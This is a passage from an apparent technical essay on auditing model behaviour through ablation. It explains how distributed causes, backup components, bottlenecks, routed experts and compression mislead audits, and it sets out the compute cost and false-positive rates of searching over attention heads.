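The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by testingthewaters, cites another Goodfire result, in which pruning the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9%. The remaining 8% could still be a lot of neurons, even though the result sounds highly localized. In Kimi K3, which uses about 4.5 million routed neurons per token, 8% would be about 360,000. Testingthewaters praises the work but points out that interpretability was meant to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations, and ordinary text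 may not bring out such behaviour.

### Five causal shapes

The errors in an audit depend on how the model produces the behaviour. When many components each contribute a little, as in model B, measuring direct effects works, but ablating one component at a time can miss the cause because each effect may fall below the auditor's threshold. Pruning an attribution graph carries the same risk, since it drops the least influential nodes. Grouping the thirty components into one supernode would fix this if the auditor recognizes that they belong together.

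When a main cause has a backup, as in model C, the necessity test can mislead the auditor. The search finds the main component and the sufficiency test confirms it, but switching it off doesn't change the answer. The auditor may then dismiss a real cause. Or the auditor may see the margin fall by 0.9, disable the component permanently and never find the backup. In both cases the auditor misses a cause. Conditional co-ablation makes the second error less likely by repeating the search with the main component off.

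When a behaviour depends on a single bottleneck, the necessity test gives a dramatic result. If the bottleneck serves only the behaviour under investigation, the audit works as intended. But super weights, super experts and some first-layer heads pass the same test for nearly every behaviour. An auditor who skips the check on unrelated tasks will falsely report such a component as the cause. The component is necessary, but it doesn't explain why the model gave this answer and not another. Copying the component's output between two matched prompts is a useful second check.

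A routed expert is easy to find because the router's scores show which few experts processed each token. The necessity test is less reliable because the router replaces a deleted expert with another. An auditor who deletes experts instead of setting their outputs to zero may miss a cause. The fourth step can also fail, because a new prompt may produce the same behaviour through a different expert. The auditor may also identify a false cause by assuming that the expert exists for this behaviour, when it probably has several other functions.

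Even if every step of an audit succeeded on the original model, the results may no longer apply once the model is compressed. The old list of components is still a sensible place to start. But if a feature detector stops responding after rounding, as Duan's results suggest it could, the auditor will miss a cause that is still there. If retraining has moved the computation to other components, an auditor who relies on the old circuit diagram will identify the wrong cause. Auditors can address both problems by repeating the ablations on the version that people will use.

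### The cost of the search

Pythia-12B has 1,440 attention heads. Testing each one takes 1,440 ablation runs, but a pair of heads that can replace each other may be visible only when both are off. The number of pairs is 1,440 × 1,439 / 2, and the number of triples is larger again by a factor of 1,438 / 3:

| Search | Runs | Time at one run per second |
|---|---|---|
| Every head | 1,440 | 24 minutes |
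| Every pair | 1,036,080 | 12 days |
| Every triple | 496,627,680 | 15.7 years |
| Stepwise, two rounds | 2,879 | 48 minutes |
| Stepwise, three rounds | 4,317 | 72 minutes |

A stepwise search tests every head, removes the one that matters most, and then tests the remaining 1,439. It suits model C, where the first round finds the main component and the second finds the backup. Model B needs more computation, with thirty rounds taking 42,765 runs. Ranking the heads once by direct effect and removing them in that order would take about thirty runs after the ranking.

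Stepwise search fails when the first round finds nothing to remove. Suppose two heads each fully compensate for the loss of the other. Ablating either one alone has no effect, so the auditor has no reason to start with either. Measuring direct effects will reveal them if they write to the output, but not if they act only through later components. The auditor could instead ablate random groups of heads. If the model still works with 10% of its heads ablated, the auditor can use groups of that size, and about one in 100 will include both heads. The auditor would then have to narrow down the group, but this still takes far fewer tests than trying every pair.

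With gradients, each round can take much less compute. EAP-IG estimates the effect of every component at once, so the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of heads. It multiplies the difference in each component's activity between two prompts by the gradient of the output, averaged over several points between the prompts. But the auditor still has to remove the main component first to find a dormant backup.

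Auditing finer units takes even more work. With 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt in Haiku has about 4,700 active features and 11 million pairs of features.

Larger searches also produce more false positives, as in the dead salmon study. If 5% of irrelevant heads pass a test by chance, testing 1,440 heads gives up to 72 false positives, and testing every pair gives nearly 52,000. Repeating the test on fresh prompts would cut these to about 4 and 2,600 if the errors are independent. Repetition would not remove general bottlenecks, which pass on every prompt because the model's output depends on them, so the auditor also has to test the remaining candidates on unrelated tasks.
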